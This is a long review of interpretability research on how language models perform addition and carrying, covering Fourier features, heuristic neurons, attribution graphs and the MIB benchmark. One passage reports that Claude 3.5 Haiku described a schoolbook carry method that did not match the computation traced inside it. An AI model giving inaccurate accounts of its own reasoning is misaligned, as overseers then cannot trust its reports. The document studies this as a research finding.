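The number base also matters. Networks trained on six-digit addition in base 15 developed readable remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 are each a product of two different primes, which lets the network solve two smaller problems, while 16 is not. The explanation may need more work, because from the wrap-around argument alone we would expect periods such as 2, 4 and 8 in base 16, where each answer digit is still a remainder.

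Being able to read the remainder from the embeddings shows only what a network has available when it starts to compute. Having the remainder there may help the network learn addition. When Fu and colleagues trained their language models further on long additions, the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with randomised numbers. But the two models had also learned different things about how numbers are used in general.

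### Six months after August

Months are a good way to separate representation from computation. Language models represent the twelve months on a circle, but a model could find the month six months after August either by rotating six steps around that circle or by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B takes the second route for months, weekdays and hours. They trained a program to find small sets of directions in the residual stream that carry the inputs or the answer. It looked for directions whose contents could be swapped between two questions with the expected effect. The model combines its two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. Probes couldn't reliably find the circle of months or weekdays at that point. It appeared at the last token only in layers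 22 to 25.

The decisive experiments copied activations between tasks. Copying the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model output February about as reliably as it answers month questions normally. When the answer from "six months after August" was copied into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers when copied into addition problems, which would not happen if the model had already added mod 12.

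The method produced the expected number in a little over 60 per cent of cases, including "echo" cases in which the model output 114 instead of 14. Months probably never need a hundreds digit, so the copied activations may leave it undetermined. The copied activations also produced the right sum for 63 per cent of the month questions that the model got wrong, which suggests that the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

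The sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours has the same Fourier features as in ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the probes' directions to change the sum inside these questions, and the answers shifted accordingly. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the probes weren't trained on these questions. However, the changes had to be ten times the natural strength, so other features probably also carry part of the sum.

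They also picked out 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP, whose outputs point most strongly in the directions that carry the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. Every other layer was still working, so the 28 neurons don't do the whole addition by themselves. Earlier layers have to bring the numbers together, and later layers have to turn the result into a token.

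Each of the 28 neurons fires at regular intervals as the sum increases, and writes to the circle with the same period. The outputs of neurons that share a period add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the circle. Two of the neurons handle parity, and removing only those two made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. In other respects, the 28 neurons resemble the pattern-matching "heuristic neurons" that other researchers have found in language models.

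The neurons in Llama's MLPs can also multiply. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs and takes their product, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that responded to the first input and another that responded to the second. The Clock identities require products of this kind. This separation is the clearest hint of a Clock, but no neuron showed it in plain addition, the simplest task, where both sums responded to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, and they didn't trace how it converts 14 into February.

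### A model that relies less on circles

Other language models may not work like Llama. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of search to Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that accepts text and images. For sums up to 99, they found 22 directions in a late layer whose contents determine the answer. Changing only the 11 that best matched Fourier features had 23 per cent of the effect of changing all 22. The same comparison in Llama-3.1-8B gave 84 per cent.

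Part of the difference may come from the tokens. Llama writes 52 as one token, while Gemma writes a 5 and then a 2. Gemma's activations just before the answer therefore have to both represent the number and select its first digit. Juan and colleagues measured these activations near the output, in layer 43 of 48. They separated the 22 directions into 9 that directly affect the choice of digit and 13 that don't. The 13 still represented the number. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping the activations along those 13 directions left that digit unchanged and changed the second digit to match the other answer in 77.6 per cent of cases. Gemma evidently computes at least some information about the second digit before it writes the first, and it seems to store much of the result in a form other than simple circles.

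## Do pretrained language models follow one procedure or many rules of thumb?

The trigonometric account treats addition as one procedure, in which a model represents numbers on a helix and combines them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) instead concludes that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to some problems and only narrow down the answer. Both accounts cover GPT-J, so differences between models can't be the only reason they disagree.

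### Finding the neurons behind a sum

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt contained only the problem, such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers went up to 300, and each was a single token. Both Llama models got 97 per cent of the additions right, Pythia 30 per cent and GPT-J 23 per cent.

The most detailed results are for Llama3-8B. On problems the model answered correctly, the researchers replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activation from a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For addition, six attention heads and the MLP layers formed a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.97.

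Three of those heads matter for all four arithmetic operations. One copies the first number to the "=" position, another the operator, and the third the second number. Because the numbers arrive separately, the MLPs at "=" have to combine them. A linear probe could recover the answer accurately only at "=", and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in these later layers. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Each operation has its own set of 3,200 neurons, although the sets overlap considerably.

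### What the neurons respond to

To see what a neuron does, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had clear stripes or blocks, which they sorted into five types of rule:

- **Range:** one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
- **Modulo:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even.
- **Pattern:** the digits of a number or the result fit a template, such as a 5 in the tens place.
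- **Identical operands:** the two numbers are equal.
- **Multi-result:** the result is one of a few unrelated values. This type occurs only in division.

Neurons that respond to the result often raise the scores of matching answers directly. For example, one neuron in the last layer responds to sums between about 240 and 270, and the answers it raises most are 254, 255 and 253. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers usually supply information to later layers instead. One neuron in layer 16 is active mainly for small numbers, but the answers it raises most, such as 922, 169 and 322, have no obvious connection to small numbers.

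A program then labelled the neurons. For a rule that covers 1,000 problems, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems that activated a neuron most and gave the neuron that rule's label if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of them. It gave at least one label to 91 per cent of the important neurons.

These labels are fairly loose. A neuron can get a label even if up to two in five of the problems that activate it most strongly break the rule, and the program checks neurons against a long list of ranges, remainders and digit patterns. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose types of rule that people recognise easily, and that these may not be the most natural way to describe the neurons.

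### How weak signals produce one answer

Each neuron has a fixed effect on the score of every possible answer, and its activation determines how strong that effect is. If neuron n has activation hₙ and changes the score of answer c by vₙ(c) per unit of activation, then the neurons' direct contribution is roughly:

- score(c) = h₁v₁(c) + h₂v₂(c) + h₃v₃(c) + …

No single neuron has to identify the answer. Here is a made-up example for 36 + 59, with three neurons that each add one point to the answers they favour:

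| Possible answer | 85 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 88 and 97 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Several answers fit each rule, but only 95 fits all three. In a real model, hundreds of neurons contribute with different strengths.

### Removing the rules

If this account is right, ablating one rule's neurons should mainly affect the problems that rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for each rule on 100 problems it covered and 100 it didn't. On the covered problems, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other problems.

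Most answers are still correct after a drop of 29 points. The researchers say this is because several other rules still apply to each problem and some neurons don't respond to problems that their rule covers.

In a second experiment, they started from a problem instead of a rule, worked out which rules applied to its numbers and answer, and ablated the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia, ablating 25 of the best-fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This experiment is the best evidence for the labels, because the researchers used them to predict which neurons would matter for a particular problem.

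The account predicts mistakes much less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, so the mistakes do not seem to come from too few rules applying. On those problems, the neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less in total. For the one-layer addition network, by contrast, Quirke and Barez could predict which carries it would miss.

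Nikankin and colleagues also looked for signs that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They examined saved versions of Pythia from step 23,000 of training, when it could first do arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, and ablating the neurons chosen for a particular problem seriously hurt performance at every stage. If Pythia ever used a different method, it had probably abandoned it by step 23,000.

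### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The study shows more of the steps between the question and the answer.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used these features rather than the model's own neurons because one neuron often has several unrelated functions. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer.

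The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | About 36 and about 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| The combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 + 9 |
| The sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The paths then come together, and the model outputs 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

This method doesn't need a separate carry. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the approximate path only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. If a model added this way, its errors would tend to be exactly 10. But the researchers chose the label "near 92" for features of varying precision, so it shouldn't be taken as an exact estimate.

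The middle row consists of what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features. They conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. It may seem odd that there is a feature for 6 + 9 in particular, when the model could go straight to "ends in 5". But a transcoder feature can't usually do this, because it adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that the first number contributes u and the second contributes v. Then:

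- [u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each digit and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, even though neither pair sums to 5. The network can avoid this problem by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then grouping those with the same sum.

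Simple neurons have the same limitation, but Llama's don't because they can multiply two signals together. The lookup-table step may therefore depend on a model's design, or partly reflect the transcoder researchers use to study the model.

### How far to trust the graph

An attribution graph describes the imitation, so researchers have to test it on the original model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which seems to make sense because 9 + 9 ends in 8. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The experiments support two separate paths, but the exact wrong answers are harder to interpret.

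Addition also helped the researchers catch mistakes in their labels. They could plot each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which isn't possible for most of what a language model does. Before they had these plots, they thought a feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5, because they had seen only text in which it was active.

The method has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from the successes. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the graphs include error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't show why a head reads from one position and not another. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way to trace some of this. If attention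 mainly delivers the numbers to "=", as it does in Llama, the omission probably matters less for a short sum than for tasks where choosing the right information is the hard part.

Several other groups have since built their own versions of the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They have reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research.

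### The same features in other kinds of text

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* at the end of a list of academic references. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the 6 + 9 feature helps to produce the final 5.

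The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active in a table of costs, where the next entry was about $9,000 more than $26,880.

To check that the feature affected the prediction in the journal example, the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore has the same function here as in a plain sum, even though the reference contains no instruction to add.

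The model can also use such features in the middle of a calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But other features detect that a multiplication is still to come and help make the 9 an input to the next step, and the model correctly answers 27.

These rules are also active in a bibliography, which we would not expect if they were only memorised responses to prompts like "36+59=". Each rule covers only a small part of addition, but the model can use it in many contexts.

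### The model's own description

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. To check whether the model had used a different method in this conversation, they also traced the answer 95 there and found the same features as in the plain sum.

The description is partly right, since the model does seem to use 6 + 9 to find the last digit. But the graph shows no step where it carries a 1 into the tens column, and the description leaves out the approximate path. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote. It has to learn to do the arithmetic without such help, because text rarely shows how people add in their heads.

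This is only one question to one model, and the graph captures only part of the computation. Still, it shows why researchers can't find a network's method just by asking. The schoolbook method gives the right answer, so nothing in the conversation suggests that the model did something else.

### Looking for the same features in single neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the transcoder may introduce features of its own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers can often do without one. They found that, on tests of grammar, circuits built from a model's own neurons could be as small and faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

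They then looked for addition features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. For each problem, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the answer. They measured how well each neuron's contribution separated problems with a given feature, such as a sum ending in 7, from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 means no separation and 0 or 1 means perfect separation.

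For each possible last digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 2 scored 0.998, but it accounted for only 3.67 per cent of the attribution on those sums and almost none on other sums. This fits the idea that many neurons each make a small contribution.

Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suspect they may track the approximate size of the sum. Together with the last-digit neurons, they look much like the two paths in Claude. But the search used only properties of the sum, so it couldn't test for lookup-table features such as one for 6 + 9.

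The researchers also searched for neurons that respond to remainders other than the last digit. They found one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, but none for remainders unrelated to decimal digits, such as those mod 3 or mod 7. Nikankin and colleagues had labelled some neurons with such remainders. Those neurons may be more useful for other operations or larger numbers, but some of the labels may also have passed a loose test by chance.

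Automatic descriptions based on ordinary text gave little indication of what these neurons do in addition. The description of one neuron that helps with sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents. A label such as "ends in 7" describes what a neuron contributes to addition, but it may have a wider role in other tasks.

### Symbols, words and code

A model can solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. Llama-3-8B got 97 per cent of a set of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, but only 75 per cent in ordinary symbols and 65 per cent as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) studied whether the model uses different neurons for each format.

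Researchers ranked neurons by importance separately for symbols, code and word problems in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers ablated all the other neurons in the later layers and left only the shared ones. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact in all these tests.

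Naganna and colleagues also labelled the shared neurons using Nikankin and colleagues' method. These are the labels for addition in Llama-3-8B, where one neuron can have several:

| What the neuron responds to | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the result | 808 | 800 | 758 |
| Remainder of the result | 596 | 606 | 558 |
| Range of the result | 387 | 389 | 411 |
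| Digit pattern in one number | 222 | 226 | 292 |
| Range of one number | 167 | 96 | 175 |
| Range of both numbers | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| Other | 61 | 80 | 98 |

The totals are similar in all three formats, but the labels of individual neurons are less stable. Only 53.9 per cent of the addition neurons had exactly the same types of label in every format, and the average across the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Most of the others kept some of their labels, so their behaviour may have changed only slightly.

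Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every format, and that it fails when the circuit's neurons have the wrong activations. The experiment doesn't quite show this. By the later layers, the neurons at the last token carry information about the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run may supply the correct answer even if the failed run went wrong much earlier, for example by misreading which numbers to add. The results from ablating neurons are better evidence for a shared circuit, but they concern problems the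 model got right.

### Are heuristics and trigonometry rival accounts?

A neuron that follows a simple rule can also be part of a wave. Suppose that s is the sum, and consider two neurons that are active under these conditions:

- cos(36° × (s − 5)) is greater than 0.9
- cos(3.6° × (s − 92)) is greater than 0.95

The first neuron is active only when the sum ends in 5, because the cosine falls to 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6. For sums below 100, the second neuron is active only from 87 to 97. Nikankin and colleagues' program would label the first neuron with a remainder or digit pattern and the second with a range. Someone looking for Fourier features would describe them as having periods of 10 and 100.

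The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama also fit both descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

Ablating the neurons for one rule can't distinguish the two accounts. If a neuron's wave peaks at sums ending in 5, removing it will mainly affect those sums, which is also what the heuristic account predicts. A better test is to use larger numbers. The second neuron above would become active again from 187 to 197 if it followed a wave with a period of 100, but not if it detected a single range.

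Some features don't seem to fit the trigonometric description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found important features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95. Numbers that begin with 9, such as 9 and 90 to 99, don't form a regular wave. The Gemma results also suggest this, since Fourier features accounted for only a small part of the effect.

The trigonometric account better explains how the neurons work together. It predicts how an answer should shift when researchers change the sum along particular directions, and those predictions held even for questions about months. A list of rules makes no such prediction and explains little about where the sum comes from. In Naganna and colleagues' table, nearly four in five of the labels for symbolic addition concern the result, but a neuron can't respond to a result between 150 and 180 unless it or an earlier part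 of the model has combined the two numbers.

The trigonometric account is incomplete at the same point because researchers haven't shown that the MLPs produce the helix for the sum by adding angles. The lookup-table features in Claude are the most concrete proposal for this step, at least for the last digit.

The two accounts mostly describe the same neurons at different levels. The remaining disagreement is over how much the waves leave out and whether "bag of heuristics" is a good name for the whole process. The name suits the final stage, where many neurons raise the scores of different answers, but it suits the earlier stages less well because in Claude the rules form a sequence, from the separate numbers to their combination and then to the sum.

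A network can follow a sound method imprecisely, so imperfect accuracy doesn't rule out a robust algorithm, though Nikankin and colleagues also take it as a sign that the models aren't using one. For example, a model can add any two whole numbers correctly by finding the last digit of the sum exactly and estimating the sum to within 5, but it will make mistakes if its estimates are sometimes too rough.

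The way a model splits numbers into tokens may also favour rules of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with one token per digit might work differently, since the methods people use depend on splitting numbers into digits.

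## Can a carry be found inside a pretrained language model?

To write the answer to 17 + 25 one digit at a time, a model needs something equivalent to a carry before it can choose the 4 in 42. It's less clear whether the model computes the carry as a separate quantity, as small networks trained on addition seem to do, or only mixed in with the rest of the sum. Kruthoff's plots of Llemma hinted at a separate quantity, but without any intervention to back them up. Later studies have intervened on pretrained models and report mechanisms for carrying, but researchers who searched for the carry itself as part of a benchmark had little success.

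### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that language models use a shortcut to add numbers. To choose a digit of the answer, a model adds the digits in that column and checks only the next column to the right. If the digits there sum to 8 or less, it adds no carry, and if they sum to 10 or more, it adds one. If they sum to 9, it guesses.

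They tested this on sums of two three-digit numbers, with 100 problems of each type. The table shows how often three models that write one digit at a time got the hundreds digit right.

| Type of problem | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
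| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models have trouble where the hypothesis predicts, but they score higher than it allows. A model that didn't use the units digits couldn't tell the last two types apart, since the tens digits sum to 9 in both. If it added a carry 70 per cent of the time, for example, it would get 70 per cent of one type right and 30 per cent of the other. At any carry rate, its two scores would total no more than 100. The actual totals are 148, 143 and 174, so all three models must use some information from the units.

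Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add a carry in uncertain cases. But if it did so without using the units digits, it would get most sums like 256 + 142 wrong, and it got 80 per cent of them right.

Baeumel and colleagues also cite evidence from linear probes. While Mistral and Gemma were generating the hundreds digit, a probe could decode the tens digit of the answer fairly well, but its accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24 per cent. They conclude that the models do not use the units at this point. However, the carry from the units depends only on whether the units digits sum to at least 10, and a model could represent that approximately without representing the exact digit.

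### Adding more than two numbers

The shortcut should fail more often as the list of numbers gets longer, because the carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28. The units could send a carry of anything from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds is either 2 or 3. (The units sum to 21, which makes it 3, and the answer is 901.)

With k numbers, for k up to 10, the carry into a column can be as large as k − 1. The carry out is therefore uncertain whenever the column's own total ends in one of the k − 1 highest digits. For four numbers, those are 7, 8 and 9. With random digits, every last digit is equally likely, so:

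- Share of columns with an uncertain carry = (k − 1)/10
- Accuracy if the model tosses a coin in those cases = 1 − (k − 1)/20

| Numbers added | Uncertain columns | Accuracy with random digits | Baeumel and colleagues' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 95% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 87.8% |
| 6 | 50% | 75% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 70% | 65% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 55.5% |

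The published predictions are slightly higher because they are calculated as if every possible column total were equally likely, although a total of 9 is much more common than 0 or 18.

The first-digit accuracy of Mistral and the two Gemma models fell along much the same curve, then dropped further below it from about eight numbers onwards. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8 per cent of first digits right with two numbers, which is above the curve, so the curve is not quite the upper bound that Baeumel and colleagues describe.

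A model that looked only one column ahead could also do better than the curve by guessing the more likely outcome. When the tens digits of three numbers sum to 8, the tens column carries only if the units sum to at least 20. This happens in 12 per cent of cases, so always guessing "no carry" would be right 88 per cent of the time. The close match is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show that the models guess with even odds or that they can't look more than one column ahead.

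Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it got every problem right in both types where the tens sum to 9. It had trouble when a carry had to cross between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the thousands digit, which is in the answer's first token. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for problems like this. The much larger Llama-3-70B got the digit right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when the carry started in the hundreds and 79 per cent when there was no carry.

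### A carry signal in Gemma

To look for the mechanism, Baeumel and colleagues took a group of neurons in MLP layers 28 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B that respond to the tens column. They copied these neurons' activations from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, where they don't. If the neurons convey the carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6.

Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8 points. The donor's first digit in this example is 8, so the swap did not simply copy the donor's answer.

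This is good evidence that these neurons influence the carry. But the two problems also have different tens digits, and the group of neurons is large, so the swap may change more than the carry. Quirke and colleagues addressed this problem in their small networks by using matched donors. A matched donor here could be 347 + 212, which has different tens digits but still no carry. If the carry explains the effect, swapping from this donor should leave the 5 unchanged.

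### Circuits for single digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each produce one digit of the answer. They gave every neuron a Fisher score for each column. The score is high if the neuron's activation is similar across problems with the same pair of digits in that column but differs between pairs. For example, a neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may help produce the units digit, because all three problems have 7 + 1 in the units column.

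They then swapped one group of neurons at a time between problems. Copying the activations of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swaps changed the answer exactly as intended in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The figures for Llama 3 70B were about half as large. The groups were also large, together containing about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer of the 8B model.

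None of the problems used to choose the neurons had a carry. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The answer should become 582 if the units group also conveys the carry, and 572 if it conveys only the digit. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. Swapping the tens group likewise changed the tens digit without adding a carry to the hundreds.

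They infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. This may be right, but their selection method was likely to miss neurons that detect carries. If a neuron activates only when there is a carry, its activation would not have varied on carry-free problems, so it would have scored poorly for every column. The experiment also doesn't locate the separate mechanism.

Swapping the tens group in Gemma did change the hundreds digit, and this difference from Llama probably comes from the output format. When Gemma produces the hundreds digit, the tens matter only for whether they produce a carry. Llama has to produce all three digits at once, so most of its neurons that respond to the tens presumably help produce the tens digit.

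### The carry as a benchmark problem

Mueller and colleagues made the carry one of the targets in MIB, their benchmark for interpretability methods. They start with a hypothesis about how a model adds two-digit numbers, written as a small causal model. If the numbers have tens digits X₁₀ and Y₁₀ and units digits X₁ and Y₁, then:

- Carry = 1 if X₁ + Y₁ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise
- Last digit of the answer = (X₁ + Y₁) mod 10
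- Remaining digits = X₁₀ + Y₁₀ + Carry

The paper's task description defines the carry as 1 when the units sum to "greater than 10", which would wrongly exclude sums of exactly 10, such as 3 + 7. Only 9 of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 10, so this error would explain little of the results below even if the code also contained it.

The carry is a causal variable, so one can predict how the answer should change if only the carry changes. In 17 + 25, the units sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the units sum to 7, so the carry is 0. Replacing the first problem's carry with the second's makes the tens digit 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and leaves the units digit at 2, so the answer becomes 32.

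A method has to find features of the language model's activations that behave like a carry. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, replaces those features with their values from 30 + 47, and checks whether the model now answers 32. This is a demanding test because 32 isn't the right answer to either problem. Copying too little would leave the answer at 42, and copying everything at a late layer would change it to 77.

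The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. Half of the pairs are random. In the other half, the two problems have the same tens digits but different carries, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. An intervention with no effect would score about 25 per cent, because the model would give the predicted answer for the random pairs in which both problems have the same carry (about half of them) and for none of the others.

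Mueller and colleagues included only problems that the model answered correctly without any intervention, so an inability to add can't explain a low score.

### Searching for a direction

A model need not store the carry in a single neuron. For example, it might store the carry in the sum of two entries of an activation vector. If the vector is (4, 2) for the original problem and (1, 1) for the donor, replacing either entry alone with the donor's wouldn't transfer the donor's sum of 2. Changing the vector to (2, 0) would. It would also preserve the original difference of 2 between the entries, which might represent something else.

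Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that allow such a swap. If the columns of a matrix Q are the chosen directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, then the new activation vector is:

- h_new = h_original + QQᵀ(h_donor − h_original)

The product QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them during training, without changing the language model, until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible.

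Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four simpler methods. The "full vector" method swaps the whole activation vector. The other three break it into neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features, then learn which to swap. They applied every method to the residual stream at each layer, both at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the second number.

The table gives the average score over all layers, with the best layer in brackets.

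| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected principal components | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Full vector | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as at chance and the Llama results as showing "only faint signs of success". In Llama, DAS failed on about a third of the pairs, even at the best layer and with directions trained for this purpose. On multiple-choice questions, DAS in the same model scored 100 at the best layer for the answer itself and 91 for the position of the correct option. The method works well on some variables, so its trouble with the carry is informative. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on the carry than individual neurons, as in the benchmark overall.

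The benchmark became the basis of an open competition later that year. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that only one team entered the part on causal variables. One of its methods added a simple nonlinear function to DAS during training. On facts about cities in Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to 84. On the carry, the method scored 53 on average and 65 at the best layer, practically the same as DAS. The team also had a more flexible method, but didn't enter it for arithmetic.

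*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a later attempt that was no more successful. The researchers intervened on activations in two ways, using a learned carry subspace with several dimensions and copying short stretches of the residual stream. Neither intervention supported a simple causal account of the carry, though the researchers caution that such failures don't show that carry information is absent. Giving a model written reasoning about the sum did clearly affect its answer, so a model that writes out its working may depend less on a hidden carry.

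### A near-perfect circuit for the same task

MIB also has a track for finding circuits, and there the methods did extremely well on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness:

- f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the answer to a donor problem. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by its activations on the donor problem, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit favours the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

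A method produces a series of circuits, from one with a tiny fraction of the model's connections up to the whole model. The circuit–model distance is the average gap between f and 1 over this range of sizes, so zero is best. Random circuits have a distance of 0.75, while the best methods have a distance of 0.00, averaged over addition and subtraction. These methods use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each connection took its value from the donor problem.

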